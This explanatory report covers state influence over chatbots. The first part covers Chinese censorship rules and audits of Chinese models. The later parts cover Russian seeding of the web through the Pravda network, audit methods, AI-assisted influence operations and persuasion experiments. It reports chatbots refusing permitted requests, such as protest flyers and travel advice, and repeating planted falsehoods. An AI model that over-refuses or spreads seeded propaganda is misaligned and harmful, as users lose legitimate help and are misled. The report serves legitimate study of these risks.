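The Chinese government controls the country's own chatbots much more directly. Since 15 August 2023, developers have had to follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires them to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It also prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. The agency counted 238 services that registered in 2024.

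A draft Chinese national standard from May 2024 sets out practical steps for developers. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise counts 31 risks in the standard and concludes that political censorship is the priority. Developers have to filter their training data and monitor both users' questions and the model's answers, using keyword lists, automatic classifiers and human staff. They also have to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month as censorship instructions change. A model must refuse to answer more than 95 per cent of the questions on a list of prohibited ones.

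Companies run these tests themselves, and the authorities then run their own before approving a chatbot. Provincial regulators often expect higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent.

The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published an English translation, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. The rules on training data look hardest to enforce. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can use forbidden data and conceal it. Regulators can check a chatbot's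 answers much more easily, because they only have to ask it questions.

Regulators have also shown some interest in the data. Pan and Xu quote the Cyberspace Administration's own account of a 2025 campaign in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their filters for political content. Chinese models can therefore acquire the government's views from a web that censors have already purged, and from developers who then train and filter the models to satisfy the regulator.

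The Interim Measures do not apply to services that are unavailable to the public in mainland China, so a company could build a less restricted model for foreigners. Training a second model would add to its costs, however.

### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu compiled 145 questions about Chinese politics from censored social media posts, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They put each question 100 times to four Chinese models and five American ones. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

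A false answer, unlike a refusal, gives users no sign that information is missing. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer avoided the subject of internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".

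Chinese training data alone does not easily explain these results. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if the training text mattered, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics that people in China can discuss, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. The tested version of ChatGLM, released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused much less often than later Chinese models, though its academic origins might also explain this. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and does not prove that the rules caused the censorship.

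Chinese models also promote the government's position. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard tested Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao with ten false claims from media affiliated with the Chinese state, on subjects such as Taiwan's democracy and the South China Sea. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 per cent of the time.

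NewsGuard tested only ten claims, chosen because they were false and served Beijing, so the six-in-ten result does not apply to answers about China in general. It also combines answers that endorsed a claim with answers that only failed to dispute it, and the second group would include some of the refusals that Pan and Xu counted separately.

Broader comparisons show the same pattern. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of their questions. In *Model Audit*, the answers from its successor, V4 Pro, differed little between the two languages because the English answers were already strongly pro-China. These described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy" and its courts as fundamentally fair.

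*Cross-Model Audit* ranks models by combining many paired comparisons into a single score, as chess ratings do with games. On that scale, the odds of judges picking V4 Pro's answer as the more pro-China one were about forty times those for the average model. An audit that only compared each model's Chinese answers with its English ones would have made V4 Pro look like one of the least biased models.

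These models have many users outside China, partly because they are cheap. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies that build products on them could pass on the censorship without noticing. It may affect even questions that don't seem political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because stones near that section carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

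### Does every model favour its home country?

Critics of these studies can object that all models depend on some country's dominant sources, and that researchers notice the bias only when the country is China. This is partly true. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares models from different regions and finds that differences in how they rate political figures largely follow region and language. Loaiza (2025) found that five of six models rated press freedom in their home country more favourably than their ratings of other countries would predict. Waight and colleagues also report signs that public health agencies influence what chatbots say about vaccination schedules, so the mechanism is not limited to propaganda.

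Democracies also have state-funded news. Li and colleagues found that state media supply 7.7 per cent of web pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.4 per cent of those in Scottish Gaelic. But all these pages come from editorially independent broadcasters, which can criticise the government that funds them.

That difference seems to matter. The audit of 37 countries found that, where the press was freest, chatbots did not describe the government more kindly in the country's own language. If local sources always favoured the local government, that advantage would appear in every country. The Llama experiment also supports this. Ordinary Chinese web pages made the model somewhat more favourable to Beijing, as the objection predicts, but scripted news had a larger effect.

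The objection applies more strongly to how these studies measure bias. Judges chose the more favourable of two answers, but an English answer about China is not necessarily correct. A chatbot trained mostly on American newspapers may be too critical of China in English as well as too favourable in Chinese. Comparing tone cannot settle this, so factual errors are better evidence, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist, which no country's sources support.

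American models also sometimes apply other governments' restrictions on speech. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies, including DeepSeek, for material that criticised political leaders. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of requests about five freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied.

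Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same, and one of its responses said that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Neither this test nor the work of Waight and colleagues shows that Beijing manipulated the American companies, as Osmonbekov notes. The models may have learned that such criticism is dangerous in some countries and applied this too widely. Developers can apparently avoid the problem, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests, although Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five about Xi.

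## Do chatbots repeat planted stories they find on the web?

Chatbots sometimes repeat planted stories. Audits of Western chatbots since 2025 have produced headline rates from 5 to 57 per cent, which differ mainly because the auditors asked different kinds of questions and counted different things as failures. In the largest audit, from December 2026, fewer than 10 per cent of answers matched Russian narratives. The risk seems much higher in the first hours of a new story, before reliable outlets have written about it.

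### From a question to a cited page

When asked about recent events, a chatbot with web search usually turns the question into one or more queries for a search engine. It then reads text from the pages returned, writes an answer and links to some of those pages. Claude uses Brave and Gemini uses Google's own index, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank in Washington. OpenAI has used a mixture of Bing and Google.

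Chatbots can cite quite different sources for the same question. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compares four assistants on 100 claims about subjects that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o was more likely to cite unreliable ones on sensitive topics.

Nobody checks the pages for accuracy before the chatbot answers. The model can compare them with each other and with what it learned in training, which works well when Reuters and several fact-checkers have covered the subject. If hardly any reliable pages answer the question, most of what the model reads may come from whoever planted the story. Researchers call this gap a *data void*, a term they first used for search engines.

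A void in web coverage can be as narrow as a single number. In 2026 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked Claude about a claim that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians dying every month while trying to cross the Tisza River into Hungary to avoid the draft. Claude repeated the claim, according to the news site Decode39. NewsGuard traced the claim to a Russian influence operation. Ukrainian officials had reported 70 such deaths across all the country's borders in four years. Many outlets had covered draft evasion, but few would have had reason to publish a page saying that Human Rights Watch never gave this figure.

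Independent publishers widen the voids when they block AI companies. FDD cites a study by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, which found that 71 per cent of major news sites block AI systems from fetching their pages to answer questions. This gives state media the same advantage in retrieval as in training data.

### The Pravda network

Eleven sites in the Pravda network had repeated the Tisza claim. Researchers suspect this network more than any other of planting stories for chatbots to repeat. France's VIGINUM agency exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and linked it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. It has since grown from over 190 sites to almost 300, with versions for audiences in more than 80 countries.

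The sites do little or no reporting of their own. Valentin Châtelet of the Atlantic Council, quoted by FDD, calls the network an "information laundromat" for stories from Russian news outlets and Kremlin-aligned Telegram channels. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers remove the network's pages from their model's training data. That is almost 10,000 articles a day. Every two days, the network published about as many articles as Recorded Future had counted on all of CopyCop's imitation newspapers by March 2024. NewsGuard counts only 207 distinct false claims in the network's articles, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*.

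Very few people seem to follow the network. The 67 Telegram channels linked to it averaged 43 subscribers each, and its accounts on X had 23 followers, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. The websites have no search function, their menus are crude, and scrolling often fails.

### Was it built for chatbots?

These oddities led the American Sunlight Project (2025), a US non-profit, to conclude that the operators appeared to have set up the sites to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content rather than to reach human readers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", another name for seeding. NewsGuard made a firmer claim a few days later. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote that NewsGuard had confirmed a deliberate strategy.

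They cited a talk in Moscow in January 2025, in which John Mark Dougan told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan runs CopyCop, and someone else built Pravda. His talk is good evidence that people working for the Russian state had thought of seeding, but much weaker evidence that seeding was Pravda's purpose.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) considers the network "almost certainly" intended to shape models' answers, a claim nearly as confident as NewsGuard's. It reports finding the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and further signs that models had absorbed them. But Common Crawl collects pages from all sorts of sites, so finding Pravda there is weak evidence of its purpose. DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025)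 found that people had added Pravda links to Wikipedia articles and to Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. Chatbots cited Wikipedia more than any other site in FDD's test, so links there could give Pravda another, indirect route to them.

The main challenge came from *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots and got 34 answers with links to Pravda. All 34 came from narrow prompts, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, and none from prompts about three widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that if seeding had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions, and they attribute them instead to gaps in reliable information.

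The results from Alyukov and colleagues are good evidence that Pravda has not corrupted chatbots' answers in general. They are weaker evidence of why the network exists, because anyone planting stories would sensibly target data voids, the questions that nobody else answers. Riddle Russia, a site that publishes analysis of Russian politics, sees no contradiction between the data voids and the broader trend that NewsGuard described. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void on purpose.

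Whoever funds the Pravda network may simply be paying for volume, as the Internet Research Agency's funder partly did, which would also explain the millions of unread articles. Automated copying produces a lot of volume for very little money. The operators have not published their aims and no leaked contract has revealed them, so seeding chatbots is a plausible but unproven motive.

### The audits

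NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. All ten repeated some of the stories and seven cited Pravda articles directly, according to Gizmodo. Six repeated a story that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, which had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues carried out their own audit partly in response to NewsGuard's.

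Later studies looked beyond Pravda. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted how often chatbots cited any source tied to the Russian state. FDD did the same for a wider group of governments. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sham human rights organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021 and that the EU and the United States have sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien reported the results for Euronews in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test chatbots on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and published the results in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

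Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro (2026) published the largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. They built a system that automatically generates questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine. It put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three from each model for every question.

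| Audit | Questions | Models and languages | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories | 10 chatbots, English | Answer repeats the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts, 416 answers | 4 chatbots, English | Answer confirms the false claim; answer cites Pravda | 5%; 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions, 300 answers | 4 chatbots, 5 European languages | Answer cites a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
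| FDD, March 2026 | About 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | 3 chatbots, English | Answer cites any state-aligned outlet, including Al Jazeera | 57% |
| Nilsson-Julien (Demos), July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | 5 models in English, French and German | Answer endorses the claim or treats it as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
| NPR, August 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false narratives | 6 chatbots, English | Answer fails at least one of three checks | About 25% |
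| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions, nearly 90,000 answers | 5 models | Answer aligns with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### Why the rates differ

Greene and Shapiro think earlier auditors overstated the problem mainly because they worked on too small a scale, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the audit with the fewest prompts also produced the lowest rate. A small sample makes a rate less certain, but the rate is as likely to be too low as too high. It takes an unusual choice of questions or a strict scoring rule to push it up. Their more convincing complaint, made in the abstract of their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), is that auditors are opaque about how they write their questions.

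A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so Alyukov and colleagues ran every prompt four times in each of two countries. Gemini's verdict on a false claim changed in 17 per cent of comparisons, while the other three chatbots' verdicts changed in only 3 or 4 per cent.

The wording of a question affects which sources chatbots cite. Maristany de las Casas wrote three versions of a question for each topic. On refugees, the neutral version was about how European states support Ukrainians. The biased one was about whether Ukrainians were taking resources from their hosts, and the malicious one was framed as a journalist's request for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to biased ones and 24 per cent of answers to malicious ones.

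ISD asked equal numbers of each, so its headline rate is the plain average, (11 + 18 + 24) ÷ 3, or about 18 per cent. Another auditor could have tested the same chatbots with a different mix and reported any of these results:

| Neutral questions | Biased questions | Malicious questions | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| One third | One third | One third | 18% |
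| 10% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

In the second row, for example, the rate is 0.8 × 11 + 0.1 × 18 + 0.1 × 24 = 13. The headline rate doubles from the first row to the last even though the chatbots do not change.

NewsGuard's usual method also includes malicious prompts, which appear to raise the error rate. According to unpublished figures reported by DW, chatbots gave wrong answers to around 16 per cent of NewsGuard's neutral and biased prompts, about half the published rate of 33 per cent. If these figures come from the same audit and the three kinds of prompt were equally common, the chatbots must have repeated the false claim in about two-thirds of their answers to malicious prompts.

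NewsGuard defends such prompts by pointing out that some people come to chatbots with an agenda and that propagandists use them to produce material. But writing an article for a propagandist is a different failure from misleading a curious reader, and an average of the two does not show how often either happens. Greene and Shapiro report results for ordinary questions about Ukraine separately, and the rate for those was even lower than for questions based on propaganda. Only the AI companies know what mix of questions people ask, which is why Alyukov and colleagues want them to release aggregated data.

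Several auditors counted citations, but chatbots often cite a page without accepting its claims. Of the 34 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links, only four used them to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claims were unverified or connected them to known disinformation. About ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which is arguably worse than leaving it out, since a reader would assume both sides had some credibility.

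FDD's 57 per cent, the highest figure in the table, counts only citations, and every prompt ended with an instruction to cite sources. Most of that figure is not about Russia, because FDD counts Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government funds, as state-aligned and reports that it appeared 52 per cent of the time. Pravda or TASS, the Russian state news agency, appeared for 20 per cent of neutral questions about Ukraine, which is the figure closest to the other audits. In one case Claude cited Pravda for casualty figures, although the first 100 Google results for the same question did not include Pravda.

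An auditor who counts citations also has to decide which sites to count. *SWARM* (2026), a collection of search results labelled by human readers, criticises judging a page only by its web address. A state outlet may publish an accurate football score, and its propaganda may appear on a harmless-looking site. ISD found ChatGPT citing an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. The link appeared next to reliable sources in the Italian, Spanish and German answers to a malicious question, which asked for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. A list of Russian domains would have missed it. Only two links in ISD's whole audit came from the Pravda network.

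FDD argues that citations are harmful even when the answer is balanced, because careful users click on them and reach more extreme material. AI chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites in the last three months of 2025, according to an Insight News Media investigation reported by Espreso. This was a small fraction of those sites' traffic.

Audits also differ in how they score the text of an answer. To pass NPR's test, an answer had to begin by correcting the claim, analyse it accurately at some point and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, which it attributed to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread the claim through a video that impersonated the magazine. A more lenient auditor might have passed the answer because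 Meta AI did mention, in the sixth paragraph, that it could find no official confirmation.

In the Demos audit, 52 per cent of answers rejected or debunked the claim. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without mentioning that a sanctioned organisation was involved. Demos did not count these in its 16.6 per cent rate, and including them would have raised it to 47.5 per cent.

Auditors also test different products under the same brand names. NPR used chatbots with web access, as an ordinary user would find them, and Alyukov and colleagues used the public websites with default settings. Demos tested models that companies supply to software developers, who decide whether to connect a search engine. A model without search cannot find recently planted stories or recent fact checks. One of the worst answers in the Demos audit came from GPT-4.1 Mini, which cited the sham organisation as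 evidence for the claim that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to warehouses near the front. OpenAI replied that this model had never been part of the public ChatGPT and had since been retired. Mistral likewise distinguished its raw model from its finished assistant.

The evidence on language is mixed. ISD found that language made little difference to how often chatbots cited Russian sources. But Policy Genome, a project that questioned Western and Russian systems about the war, concluded in January 2026 that the user's language affects how likely an answer is to contain propaganda, according to Euronews (2026). Both findings can be right, because a chatbot can link to similar pages in two languages but describe them differently.

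These differences make it unwise to treat the fall from 33 per cent to under 10 as progress over time. Chatbots have probably improved, but auditors sometimes help to fix the failures they report. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which its search summaries had failed, Bing stopped generating summaries for those questions. The Truth Social story may be another example. By the time Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots about it in April 2025, NewsGuard's report had spread the correction widely. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no answer that cited Pravda for that story.

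Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best available estimate for questions about Russia and Ukraine. It is based on far more questions than the others, including ordinary ones, and it separates repeating a narrative from citing an outlet. But software scored the answers, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that software recognises a Kremlin narrative. No model did best on every measure. Gemini never cited Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's version of events and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

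### Chatbots and search engines

NPR ran the same 30 questions through four search engines, since a user who gives up on chatbots will probably use one. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant result on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot pointed out the mistake.

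Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots may have an advantage because they can read sources in many languages. In one case, he found that the only correction of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the false narratives, while Bing's summaries failed on most of those for which they appeared. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Even so, AI Overview appeared unprompted for 27 of the 30 questions, and users cannot turn it off.

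### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, and accused him of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the story about Olena Zelenska's Bugatti. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), dated 21 October, reports that the real former student, Zyon Lewis, said he was not the man in the video.

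NewsGuard tested several chatbots that morning, as Jessica Brandt recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview did too, and it cited pages that did not mention the accusation. A reader who saw the links without opening them would have thought the claim was well sourced.

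Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, attributes this to a data void: for most of a day, the only people writing about the accusation were those spreading it. She doubts that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots, which may have picked up a story made for voters on X. If so, a new accusation and a head start of a few hours can be enough to get a false claim into a chatbot's answer, without millions of web pages.

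The audits mostly miss the period just after a story appears. NPR and NewsGuard tested 15 narratives that had appeared over about eight months, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one. If a chatbot always repeated a false story on the first day and corrected it for the next 29, an auditor testing it on a random day that month would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing the right answer. But most people would probably ask about the story on the first day, when it is getting the most attention.

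Published corrections usually help, but not always. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published articles on the claims.

In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterm elections, and Microsoft acknowledged that election information changes quickly and can lack essential context. Brandt wants chatbots to tell users when sources are few or weak, as many search engines do. In the Talarico case, a chatbot would have had to say that the accusation came from an unverified video less than a day old. Nobody has published a count of how many Texans asked a chatbot about the accusation before the fact checks appeared.

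## Do AI-assisted operations do better than troll farms did?

AI-assisted operations produce text more cheaply than troll farms did, but there is little sign that they reach more people or change more minds. The widest-reaching operation that OpenAI has exposed, Dark Clark, used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior. Experiments on persuasion are more worrying, because people who read AI-written propaganda are almost as likely to accept it as people who read propaganda written by humans. But most operations fail because hardly anyone sees their posts.

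### The Breakout Scale

Investigators use the *Breakout Scale* to rate operations by how far their material travels beyond their own accounts, regardless of how much they post. Ben Nimmo, the investigator who later called Spamouflage prolific but unsuccessful, published the scale in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He went on to work for OpenAI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic rate operations on the scale.

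| Category | What investigators have to find |
|---|---|
| 1 | The material stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms but outsiders do not spread it, or it spreads to several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It spreads to several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up |
| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it |
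| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

An operation's category depends on the furthest point that any of its material reached, not on how many people read or believed it, so a single success can raise the rating of the whole operation. In February 2026 OpenAI put "No Bell" in Category 4 because African news sites had run its articles, although its most popular Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. It put "Fish Food" in Category 3, although Rybar's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers and Fish Food's material may well have had more readers than No Bell's.

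The two companies published these ratings in 2026:

| Operation | Rated by | Category | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", the network defending Konstantin Rudnev | OpenAI, February | Low 4 | Articles in regional Argentine outlets |
| "No Bell" | OpenAI, February | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| "Fish Food" | OpenAI, February | High 3 | Wide spread on social media |
| "Cyber special operations" | OpenAI, February | None | |
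| "Tech and Tariffs" | OpenAI, June | 1 | Posts on X with little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI, August | Low 3 | Some signs of real readers on several platforms |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Anthropic, September | 4 | Daily broadcasts and local outlets |
| Iranian state institutions | Anthropic, September | 3 | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic, September | 3 | Videos on several platforms |
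| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic, September | 2 | Several platforms, no outside spread |
| LKM Company | Anthropic, September | 2 | About seventy websites with hardly any response |
| Dark Clark | OpenAI, October | 5 | Reaction from a member of the European Parliament |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | OpenAI, October | 4 | Articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | OpenAI, October | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |

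Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports ratings of 5 for Dark Clark and 4 for the Iranian operation, and says few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks are rated above 1 or 2. Bot Mutiny also gives a separate rating for the Iranians' comments.

OpenAI gave only one rating, Category 1, in its June report on two Chinese campaigns. The rating appears at the end of the Tech and Tariffs case and describes activity on a single platform. The other campaign, Data Center Bandwagon, posted on several platforms, so Category 1 does not strictly fit it, but it also gained little genuine engagement.

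Anthropic's ratings are hard to compare with each other. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) puts the Bangladeshi network in Category 3 but reports no evidence that its videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. That is close to the definition of Category 2, the Malaysian platform's rating. The Iranian institutions were also rated Category 3, because channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards carried their content. Those channels belong to the same political camp, so their carrying the content is weak evidence that it reached independent audiences.

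Bot Mutiny reports that, among the 30 operations OpenAI has exposed since 2024, those that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition, since an operation reaches Category 4 by getting into the media. Audience figures would be better evidence. One outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk, but Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

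The Iranians did repeatedly get articles published in one outlet, Middle East Monitor. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles there by four of the fake authors.

Dark Clark reached Category 5 because of the school event in Lima. According to NPR, a Polish news report about the event prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning professed supporters of Stepan Bandera from entering the country. An actual ban would have qualified as Category 6.

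Another Dark Clark story did not reach any such politician but could have done more harm. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording of a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. The scale has no level for a false alarm that officials stop in time. In Ecuador, according to Johnson, the operators spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

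### From 57 views to 150,000

Different X accounts posted six tweets generated from a single Rybar prompt, which is close to a natural experiment. The most popular tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. A model wrote both tweets, so AI authorship cannot explain the difference. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably did.

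The figures mostly support OpenAI's explanation. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The remaining factor of three to four could come from anything else, such as wording, timing or X's recommendations. Six tweets are too few to separate these influences.

Followers matter less on a platform that mainly shows people recommended videos. "Stop News", the Russian operation with an AI newsreader, had about 1,900 followers on TikTok. Its most popular video got 63,300 views and its least popular got 87, according to OpenAI, which found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further or that the media had cited them. TikTok's recommendations, which the operators could not control, presumably explain much of the difference in views.

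Posting more did not get the Chinese "cyber special operations" much engagement either. By the unit's own figures, which the ChatGPT user recorded, it made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3 per cent, got more than 300 shares or comments.

The posts against Sanae Takaichi did worse. By late November 2025, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. Most of the tweets got no response. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign.

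In all these cases the operators had enough text but lacked readers. A chatbot can write another post for almost nothing, but it cannot supply an account that already has 600,000 followers. Operators have to build such an account over years, pay its owner or take it over. Taking over an account can also make its follower count misleading. In the "Vague Focus" case, OpenAI found an X account called Focus Lens News with 17,000 followers. Someone had created it under another name in 2014, tweeted for three days and left it silent until mid-2024. Few of its followers had therefore chosen to read Focus Lens News.

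Anthropic contrasts the use of Claude by state media employees with its use by covert networks, because state media already have an audience and covert networks struggle to find one. Even in state media, a single item may have few readers. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles in Russian, and one matching post on the outlet's Telegram channel had about 2,000 views.

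### When people do read it

Persuasion experiments don't test whether propaganda reaches an audience, because researchers recruit the readers. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in December 2021 with 8,221 Americans, and reported it in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, write new articles making the same arguments. Some participants read an original, others read GPT-3's version, and a control group read neither. All participants then said whether they agreed with the article's main claim.

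| What participants read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3's articles had about five-sixths of the effect of the human-written originals (19.1 points against 23.0). When a fluent English speaker improved the prompts and picked the best articles, GPT-3 did as well as the human propagandists. The effects are large, probably because the claims were about foreign policy subjects on which many participants had no firm opinion. Participants also answered immediately and had not heard the other side.

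Wack and colleagues did a similar test with DCWeekly. American readers found the site's articles about as persuasive after it began using a language model as before. The site had therefore increased its output without becoming less persuasive. The study does not show that the site found more readers.

The more recent experiments mostly test conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a short message the model had written. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less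 accurate.

Conversations can also affect views of candidates, which are harder to change than views on an unfamiliar issue. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A pro-Kamala Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Donald Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In later tests in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

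Most documented influence operations still use chatbots to write posts. The operators linked to the Iranian opposition, who had an AI agent talk to a real activist's contacts, came closer to what the experiments suggest works best. But participants in the experiments knew they were talking to an AI and had agreed to discuss politics for several minutes, whereas an operator on X first has to get a stranger to reply.

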